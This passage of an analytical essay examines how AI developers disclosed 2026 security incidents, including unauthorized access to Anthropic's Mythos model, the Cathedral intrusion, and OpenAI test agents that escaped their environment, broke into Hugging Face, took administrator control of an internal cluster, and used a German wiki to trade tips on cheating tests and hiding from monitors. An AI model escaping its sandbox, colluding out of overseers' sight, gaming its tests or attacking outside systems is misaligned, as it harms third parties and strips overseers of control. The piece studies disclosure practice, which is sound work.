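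Broader definitions would make the summaries more informative but anonymity harder to maintain. Anonymity works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, whereas the chairs who drafted the European code assumed that its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Suppose there are five frontier developers and an agency announces that someone has stolen one unnamed company's weights. The other four would have every reason to tell worried customers that their own weights had not been stolen, and once they did, everyone would know which company was the victim.

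Delaying public notice is more promising than making it anonymous, because most of the reasons for secrecy weaken with time. A law could require the developer to tell the government within days and the public within, say, three months, unless officials found in writing that publication would still do harm. Officials rather than the developer would then decide whether a longer delay was justified, much as the US attorney general already does under the SEC's rule. The public notice could name the company and the model and explain what users should do, while the detailed report stayed confidential. Companies would have less incentive to report a theft nobody else knew about, so the penalty for concealing one would have to be much larger than $1 million.

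A fixed delay would be too long if the stolen model were already spreading. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. A sensible law would let governments do so immediately.

New York could move in this direction without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information about what followed a critical safety incident. Illinois has chosen a different compromise, requiring large developers from 2028 to hire independent auditors each year, give them access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of their findings. The audits cover whether a company follows its own safety framework, including its protection of unreleased weights. An auditor might therefore notice a theft that the company never had to report, although the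 company could redact that finding on security grounds.

### What a federal law could change

When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Several proposals circulated that autumn, including a draft bill from Anthropic and an outline that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November. Under the existing state laws, a state can let developers follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still want a copy of each report at the same time, and Illinois would also expect the federal rule to require independent audits.

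A federal rule could meet the reporting part of this test and still repeat the states' mistake about thefts. If it used the states' definition, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to tell any government in the United States unless someone was known to have been hurt. The states also don't require a federal replacement to make any report public. A federal recipient would be closer to the intelligence agencies and better able to respond to a foreign thief, but Congress would have to require developers to report the theft itself to get that benefit.

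## Anthropic in 2026: breaches made public by outsiders

A duty to report breaches to investors or a government office helps only if the developer notices them, and outsiders may disclose a breach first. This happened with two intrusions at Anthropic in 2026. In April, Bloomberg reported that a private online group had been using one of the company's restricted models for two weeks. In October, the *Washington Post* reported that a security startup had got into Anthropic's business systems. Neither intruder is reported to have taken model weights.

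### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it would not release the model generally because it was too good at breaking into software. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

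On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg's source, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, supported this with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group got in through an outside vendor's systems, with help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It had reportedly avoided offensive hacking tasks to avoid being noticed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

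An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. In the statement, Anthropic neither confirmed nor disputed the rest of Bloomberg's account.

Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict that, since those models might have been available through the same vendor. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) summarized the story a day later, when it was still unclear which vendor was involved and how far the access went. The early reports also didn't establish what the group had asked the model to do, or whether anyone had saved the answers.

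It is also uncertain when Anthropic found out. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic would normally have shut the group out if it had known, unless it was deliberately watching, so it probably learned of the access from Bloomberg's questions.

 If so, the company was not hiding anything before April 21. Its problem was detection, and no disclosure rule would have helped.

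### Cathedral, October 2026

Cathedral is a months-old startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Its founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's now-defunct cost-cutting office. Early in October, Cathedral reported to Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems. It submitted the report through Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws.

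The public learned of the breach on October 26, when the *Washington Post* described a draft of Cathedral's report, the same day Anthropic publicly filed for its share offering. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents needed less than 12 hours to find a route through an outside supplier's business software. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s article.

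Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It had closed the route and disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It had also told federal officials, which OpenAI had not done in 2023, but it did not tell the public, who learned of the breach from a newspaper.

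The two companies disagree about what the intrusion meant and how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral's draft called the weakness of ordinary business software "a wake-up call for every company in America." Anthropic said that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, and that it had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying the supplier's. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty program's rules by not disclosing all it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

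Both claims about Cathedral's conduct could be true, since researchers can read very little data and still leave steps out of their report. The complaint matters because a bounty program authorizes only testing that stays within its rules. If Cathedral broke those rules, at least part of what it did was a breach in the ordinary sense, rather than a security test with an embarrassing result. Outsiders can't judge which it was without seeing the rules and a record of what the agents did.

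Each side has a point about the risk. The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, to review the report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. A senior administration official was shocked at how quickly Cathedral had got into a company whose technology the official likened to nuclear-weapons material. But Cathedral got into sales and personnel systems and, by Anthropic's account, never came near the weights, so the 12 hours are weak evidence of how long a thief would need to steal a model.

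The Slack messages are harder to dismiss because algorithmic secrets tend to turn up in conversations about advanced models, as they did on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic's reported list of what Cathedral didn't reach doesn't mention such secrets, and a spy with the same access would have read as much as possible.

Neither company is neutral. Cathedral has raised $160 million, has contracts with three federal agencies, and gains customers if AI developers look vulnerable. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to sell shares. The two companies still agree on most of the basic facts, which is somewhat reassuring.

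### What "no evidence" means

In April, Anthropic was reported to have no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems. Such a statement describes the state of an investigation, and a company could truthfully make it before it had started looking. A company can support the claim that intruders did not reach its core systems only by searching the places where they would have left traces.

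How much the company's statement that it found nothing should reassure us depends on how likely its search was to catch an intrusion. The company could use the same words whether the search would have caught almost any intrusion or missed most of them. Similarly, the value of a developer's silence depends on how likely it would be to announce a breach.

To tell them apart, a reader needs to know which logs the investigators examined and whether the systems kept adequate logs at all. In the Mythos case, some of the relevant records presumably belonged to the vendor. The reader also needs to know what period the search covered. A search of logs from the day Bloomberg called onward would miss two weeks of use, and one of logs from April 7 onward might miss earlier use of the same contractor's access. It also matters who did the search, because a vendor that may be at fault has a reason not to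 search thoroughly.

Anthropic's reassurance covers only its "core systems", a term with no standard definition. The group had spent two weeks using the model that Anthropic was trying to restrict, which was a serious failure even if every system the company calls "core" was untouched.

A more informative statement might say that investigators had examined every request from the vendor's accounts between two given dates, that an outside firm had checked their work, and that the records showed use of Mythos Preview but no other unreleased model. Anthropic came closer to this in July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had got into three organizations' systems during tests. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the organizations had not detected the activity. Either could therefore have said in good faith that it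 had no evidence of an intrusion.

Anthropic's statement about Cathedral mixes the two kinds of claim. It flatly denied that the researchers had reached conversations, code or weights. That denial is stronger than anything it said in April, and it had had more time to investigate. But it said only that it had "no evidence" that anyone else had used the same flaws, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Ruling that out would require searching records back to when the flaws first appeared, and Anthropic can't search the records of other companies that used the software.

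The spokesperson also told the *Post* that Anthropic's monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. This is to Anthropic's credit, but "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest or had not yet flagged it. Readers would want to know how much it missed, and how long the agents had been inside when it first flagged their activity.

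General admissions of security gaps are not much more useful than general reassurances. Johnson (2026) reports in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* that Anthropic, in its filing for the share offering, acknowledged going ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses." An investor can't learn from that statement alone which defenses have gaps or whether anyone has got through them.

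"No evidence" is often the most a spokesperson can honestly say when a reporter calls, so it would be unfair to treat the phrase as a trick. A confident denial that later proves false does more damage than a cautious answer, and publishing a list of the logs examined could show an intruder where nobody looked. These reasons support a cautious first statement, but weeks later the developer can publish the dates its investigation covered, who carried it out and a firmer conclusion.

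### Why secrets get out

A developer can keep a breach secret only if everyone else who knows about it stays quiet too. In the Mythos case, those people included the members of the group, the contractor's employee and anyone they had told. In the Cathedral case, they included the startup, the supplier, the federal officials who passed the report around and Anthropic's own staff. One Anthropic employee had resigned publicly in September and criticized the company for, among other things, relying on conventional business software.

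The more people know about a breach, the less likely it is to stay secret. If 40 people know and each has a 2 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret is about 45 percent for one year and about 9 percent for three. If only five people know, the chance for three years is about 74 percent. These figures assume that people act independently, which is not really true, but the effect of numbers is why an executive who wants secrecy will tell as few people as possible, leaving out engineers, officials and other developers who could help.

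Motives probably matter more than numbers. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos amounted to a challenge to outsiders, like a hacking contest in which claiming to have got in is part of winning. People who break in to impress others need those others to know about it. Cathedral had a product to sell and, according to people familiar with its plans, wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading AI developers, so Anthropic could hardly have expected it to stay silent.

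When outsiders are that likely to expose a breach, even a company that cares only about its share price gains little by staying silent. If an outsider reports the breach first, the developer's own account appears as a reply to that report.

Anthropic had one good reason to wait in October. Other companies used the flawed software, so an announcement before the supplier had fixed it could have put them at risk. That reason no longer applied after the fix, so Anthropic could then have published a short notice without naming the supplier.

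Breaches don't always become public quickly, though. OpenAI told its whole staff about the 2023 breach, but the public didn't learn of it for more than a year. An executive who needs to keep a breach secret only until the next sale of shares, or until a stolen method is out of date, may reasonably expect to succeed.

### Thieves who have no reason to talk

The argument that a breach will become public even if the developer stays silent depends on who broke in. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would want to keep using it, and to keep its access so that it could steal the next one. It would have no reason to contact Bloomberg or write a report. Its staff face severe penalties for talking, and the developer may never learn of the theft.

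The breaches that outsiders reveal are therefore not a representative sample of all breaches. Suppose hobbyists and security researchers break into AI developers' systems ten times, and states also break in ten times. If eight of the first group's intrusions become public but only one of the states' does, the public will think states are responsible for one in nine intrusions, when they are actually responsible for half.

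Some observers have tried to fill this gap by inference. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get access to Mythos, then "it's already been breached by China." The official quoted by the *Post* was more careful, saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese were potentially not far behind. A capable state could plausibly have used the same routes, but Lindner offered no evidence that one already had. Anthropic expects foreign governments to try harder to reach its models as their hacking abilities improve, according to Johnson.

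A developer that has lost weights to a state might correctly conclude that nobody will ever expose the theft. Fear of exposure therefore gives companies a reason to disclose breaches by intruders like Cathedral, who would have publicized them anyway, but much less reason to disclose the thefts that matter most to national security. To learn of those thefts, the public depends on the developer noticing them and on someone other than the thief being willing or obliged to report them.

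The known cases may also make intrusions look more harmless than they are. The Mythos group reportedly stayed away from hacking tasks, and Cathedral says it read as little as it could. People who have done little damage risk less by describing what they did. Someone who had used Mythos to steal money would have been unlikely to demonstrate their access to a reporter.

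## OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026: disclosure in stages

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI eventually published far more about this breach, which it had caused, than about the hacker who read its forum in 2023. But its account came out in stages over five weeks, and anyone who read only the first would have misjudged how large the incident was and how much warning OpenAI had had.

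### What OpenAI knew and what it said

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, a few days after stopping the intrusion. It described an attack that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish. Hugging Face listed what it still didn't know, including which model had powered the attack and whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

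OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, read this and on July 17 asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unexpected activity by models under test, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials after its breach, so the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

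Most of the dates in the middle column below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and some forbidden internet access | None |
| June 27 | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | None |
| July 5 | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server | None |
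| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | No one has made the connection | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown AI system |
| July 19–20 | After a third alert, staff trace the breach to OpenAI's tests and tell Hugging Face | None |
| July 21 | Investigation under way | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
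| July 28–29 | Investigation continues | OpenAI adds that the models used accounts on four other services, and announces an outside review |
| August 5 or 6 | Investigation continues | Two OpenAI employees tell a conference that the trouble began in May |
| August 26 | Main findings complete | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish their reports |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before it knew who the attacker was, which turned out to be useful because OpenAI, the company responsible, read the disclosure. OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face anyway once it found the credentials, but without the disclosure it would not have known there was a breach to match them with.

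### How the account changed

In its July 21 post, OpenAI attributed the breach to "a combination of OpenAI models" but did not say how many agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) were involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. In August, OpenAI reported that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories.

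In the July post, OpenAI also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI did not mention the two earlier alerts or what one of its teams had seen in May. The public first heard about the May events at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that companies usually put such details in a blog post or written report, whereas OpenAI gave them on stage after the organizers invited it to speak.

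OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, acknowledges that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." The technical report published the same day has nearly the same sentence, but with "could have" instead of "should have."

OpenAI also disclosed the compromise of its own infrastructure in stages. In July, it wrote that the models had gained extra privileges in its research testing environment before reaching the internet. In August, it disclosed that on July 19, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These events did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, which might explain why OpenAI left them out at first. They are still relevant to judging how well OpenAI protects its models.

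Some of the gaps were unavoidable. Nobody could have counted 1,200 agents by July 21, because the count took weeks and a great deal of automated reading. But OpenAI could have disclosed the earlier alerts. It had opened a security incident on July 5, and by the early hours of July 20 its staff were deleting administrator accounts that the models had created. It may not yet have understood how these events were connected, but it knew they had happened. One sentence saying that there had been earlier alerts, and that the company was reviewing how it had handled them, would have given readers a much better idea of the problem.

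OpenAI's July 28 update was accurate but easy to misread. It said that no models planned for upcoming release were involved "in exploiting Hugging Face." In August, OpenAI reported that a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had taken part in the July 19 compromise of OpenAI's own systems. That model was not meant for release either, so the July statement was true. But OpenAI was reportedly about to preview its most powerful model to the White House, and an official reading the update could easily have concluded that no model closely related to Astra had taken part in any compromise.

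### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI let two staff members of METR and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the incident. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, four more than planned. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

OpenAI chose the period the reviewers could study, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events of May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on July 19. The review also did not cover the company's investigation process or planned fixes, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from July 7 or later. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of the earliest warnings and the damage to its own systems. The company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate that account.

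OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the review. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A bigger difficulty was that they had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable."

The reviewers wrote in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent. David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised a similar point as a criticism. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that the reviewers' access depended entirely on OpenAI and that they wanted to stay in its good graces.

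The review is still good evidence about what the agents did during the attack, since the reviewers read raw transcripts and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. It provides very little evidence about how OpenAI's managers behaved, because the reviewers weren't asked to examine that. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

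### Casar's letters

On August 10, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions and asked it to release the logs. They asked what rules governed when OpenAI had to tell affected companies, other developers, police or governments, and whether OpenAI had followed those rules. The senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024, by contrast, had not asked why it kept its first breach quiet.

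OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline, and mostly referred to the reports and the conference talk. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient on September 2. He said that the incident was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested," and that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators did not count as public release.

He also listed the questions that OpenAI had left unanswered. Among them were:

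- how many times its models had reached the internet without authorization from a training or test environment;
- how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorized limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone;
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported;
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident;
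- what had become of the credentials and data the models took.

OpenAI could reasonably refuse some of Casar's requests. No company can guarantee that an incident will never recur, and complete logs might contain Hugging Face's secrets and working methods of attack. But the number of earlier incidents, which only OpenAI could have supplied, would help an attacker very little, and Congress could have used it to judge whether this was an accident or part of a pattern.

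### The German wiki

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German website for programmers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents then made at least 15,000 edits and used its pages for about two months to trade tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

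OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Reuters also reported claims by unnamed employees that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the episode. The researchers noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests but doesn't prove that staff had found the pages and intervened.

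OpenAI said it had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning a model had acted against its developers' intentions, rather than as a security incident that called for a public notice. It had not announced the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also argued that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such events.

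The category makes some sense. Since anyone may edit a public wiki, the agents did not need to steal a password or read private data. But the moderators had spent time deleting thousands of pages without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI could have told them without classifying the incident.

### How the category decides who hears

Security teams have well-known customs about whom to notify after a break-in, and OpenAI followed some of them. On July 6, the day after the second alert, it privately told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw the agents had used. Customs are different in misalignment research, where scientists study a model's odd behavior and publish when they have something new to report.

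That an incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" is a poor reason not to disclose it, because the public also needs to know how often such incidents happen. Novelty is a sensible test for scientific papers, but a developer that applies it to disclosure will publish only one example of each kind of failure, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether it happened once or fifty times.

Classifying incidents as either security or misalignment also weakens any promise to disclose only one kind. Suppose a developer announces every incident it classifies as security, but its staff classify a third of its serious incidents as misalignment, which it doesn't announce. If the chance of a serious incident was 20 percent a year, as in the earlier example about OpenAI's silence, outsiders who see no announcement for a year should still think there is about an 8 percent chance that one occurred. Someone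 who thought the promise covered everything would put the chance at zero. This can happen even when the staff are honest, because the events are often hard to classify.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the division between safety and security can also leave people inside a company uninformed. One team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. In its technical report, OpenAI admitted that such behavior does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security, and promised clearer rules on which teams must be involved.

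Calling something a security incident does not guarantee publication. OpenAI called the July 5 compromise a security incident but told the public nothing about it for a month. No customer data was involved, which was also one of OpenAI's reported reasons for staying silent in 2023.

A better rule would depend on what happened to other people rather than on the cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines dangerous incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm" to individuals, property or the environment. Under that kind of test, a developer would have to tell the owner of any outside system that its models had used without permission, and the researchers could debate how to classify the incident afterward. The rule would still need a threshold, since almost any event could have caused some harm.

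European law has not settled this problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit cleanly into either of the EU code's reporting categories, security breaches and serious harm. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report came before the press coverage, the confidential system worked as designed but told the public nothing; otherwise, the Commission learned of the wiki from the press. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had answered Europe while stonewalling Congress.

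### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

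Those two judgments are compatible. A government that runs a health portal has to find out for itself whether anyone saw patients' records, which gets harder as logs expire and staff forget. Even if the breach later proves harmless, Australian officials were unable to check for three months because they did not know about it.

If the delay occurred because OpenAI did not know in June what its agent had done, its problem was detection, as Anthropic's apparently was with Mythos. If OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia, the problem was the lack of a reporting deadline. A useful public account would therefore give both the date of the breach and the date OpenAI first had evidence of it.

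### The disclosure framework

On September 5, the day after the Nightingale report, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for disclosing misalignment within weeks, and it did so on September 16. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which kinds of examples the company will report, how it decides on and prepares a disclosure, and what each report will include. OpenAI labeled the framework voluntary. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company also began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

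The framework came with six reports about events from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. The four cases in that article involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

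These cases are evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI publishes. In early September it defended its decision not to disclose the wiki. Six weeks later it published incidents that, as far as anyone knows, no journalist had forced it to disclose. The cases also show how little the public knew in July. On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. That may still be true, since a "critical" incident need not be as bad as that breach, but few readers would have guessed that so many other cases would follow.

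The lag is the framework's main weakness so far. A case from May that is published in October is useful to researchers, but it comes too late for the owner of an affected website who needs to replace a password. Outsiders also can't tell whether the 19 cases are most of the total or a small sample. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that OpenAI's agents had reached a dozen more websites, and that OpenAI had given details only of the attack on Hugging Face. In one case, the agents' requests left a user's access key in a public log.

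OpenAI could publish a quarterly count of incidents at each level of severity, including those still under investigation. That would answer Casar's question about numbers without revealing how any incident worked.

### Generous, or too late to be useful?

OpenAI did more to disclose the Hugging Face breach than the law clearly required. US state laws arguably did not oblige it to report the breach at all. It announced its responsibility within about a day of making the connection, and then published updates more often than the four-week interval in the European code. In its August documents, it quoted the agents' reasoning at length, admitted mistakes and called the incident a "warning shot." Much of the criticism above relies on facts that OpenAI chose to publish, and critics would have had less evidence if it had said nothing.

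But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent in July. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, gone public and reported the attack to the police, so OpenAI's role would very likely have come out. In the wiki case, nobody comparable was asking questions, and OpenAI stayed quiet until researchers and reporters exposed the incident. That incident was also much less serious, which may fully explain the difference. Still, the two cases fit the idea that a developer discloses more readily when somebody else already has the evidence.

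Some people also thought the first announcement had a commercial purpose. OpenAI wrote in the headline that it and Hugging Face were partnering to address an incident, and in the post it invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* OpenAI was right to describe the models' capabilities, because they were relevant to defenders, but it was less justified in doing so at length while leaving out its own missed alerts.

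Those omissions mattered because people had to make decisions before August 26. After reading the July post, another developer would probably have checked its test environment for unknown software flaws. The August reports would also have led it to ask whether its on-call staff knew when to stop a test, which is probably the more important lesson. With only an incomplete account, Congress was drafting questions and the administration was discussing a review process for new models. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, whose company had been the victim, asked OpenAI on July 25 to release the details so that others could study them.

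OpenAI therefore disclosed too little at first, though it was fairly open by the end. Still, it would be a mistake to punish a developer for every fact it adds in a second account. If critics treat each addition as proof of a cover-up, the next company will wait until its investigation is finished, and the public will get five weeks of silence instead of a partial warning. It is fairer to criticize a developer for leaving out facts it already had. A first notice can be short, but it should mention earlier alerts, separate what investigators have ruled out from what they haven't yet examined, and give a date for the next update. Hugging Face did most of this in its notice within days.

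### When the developer is the victim

It would be risky to infer from this record that OpenAI would announce a theft of its own weights. In July, another company suffered the harm, kept the logs and disclosed the incident publicly. If OpenAI's weights were stolen, OpenAI would be the victim, and there might be no other company to disclose the theft first.

OpenAI also had less to lose by being open in July than it would after a theft. The intruders were its own models, which it could shut down, so a detailed account could not help a human thief. OpenAI could even present the incident as evidence of how capable its models were. A company whose weights were stolen would have to admit that someone else had its most valuable asset, with no similar benefit. The record doesn't show that OpenAI would hide a theft either, since it could have much better reasons for silence in that case than it had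 with the wiki.

The failures inside the company apply more directly to weight theft. Staff saw two alerts, traced them to a test and let testing continue or resume. A human thief who used a test environment as cover might benefit from the same habit, because an engineer could attribute the activity to the models. Disclosure would also depend on how OpenAI classified the incident, since its voluntary framework covers only the behavior of models. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, OpenAI could call that misalignment and report it under the framework, possibly months later, but the framework would not apply if a person stole the same file.

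## Four developers and one testing company: who was warned, and when

OpenAI's competitors also read its July 21 announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar, and found that they had. The fault lay in tests run by Irregular, a company that also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Models from all four developers had got into real organizations' systems during Irregular's tests. These events are an unusually clear test of peer warning, in which a developer tells others about an incident so that they can look for the same fault.

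Before developers release a new model, Irregular helps them measure how well it can hack. In an exercise called "capture the flag," the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. In one scenario, the fictional company's name was also a real company's web address, and several developers' models attacked the real company.

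### From OpenAI to Anthropic and back

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding the first suspicious transcripts. By July 24 it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and began contacting the three organizations on July 27, and told the public on July 30.

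In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company with the unlucky name and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

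Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. Anthropic itself had overlooked the earliest of the three incidents, which dated from April, for about three months. Once OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to look, Anthropic found the incident in two days. This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that disclosure helps other developers.

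OpenAI benefited too. According to Anthropic, Irregular had not known about the open connection before Anthropic's review. OpenAI (2026) later reported that Irregular told it on July 29 that its models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI had missed this failure and had published a different one eight days earlier. Irregular warned OpenAI privately and quickly, perhaps partly because Anthropic was about to publish, and Irregular knew which customers had used the faulty tests.

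OpenAI could not have sent such a targeted warning on July 21. Its models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody left open. A private notice to other users of the flawed software would have described a different problem from Anthropic's and might not have prompted its review. Anthropic was helped by the more general news that models under test could escape and attack third parties. A developer often can't tell who shares its weakness, which is a good reason to publish at least an outline of what happened.

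How much a public warning helps still depends on what its readers do. On July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute began a hacking test in which it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could work as real attackers do. It later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond what the test allowed, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. According to OpenAI, the institute had not explicitly told the models how they could and could not use the internet.

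### Four announcements in seven weeks

An Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), but the public heard from the developers one at a time.

| Developer | Learned of the problem | Told the public | What prompted the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 23–24 | July 30 | Its own review |
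| OpenAI | July 29 | August 4 | Irregular's notice |
| Meta | Late July | August 5 | A press report |
| Google | Late July | September 18 | A press report |

OpenAI said that its model had exploited a basic weakness in the real website and then operated the site with credentials it had found. It said the affected parties knew, and promised clearer procedures for notifying people about incidents. The same announcement covered the British test, which OpenAI had learned about only the day before.

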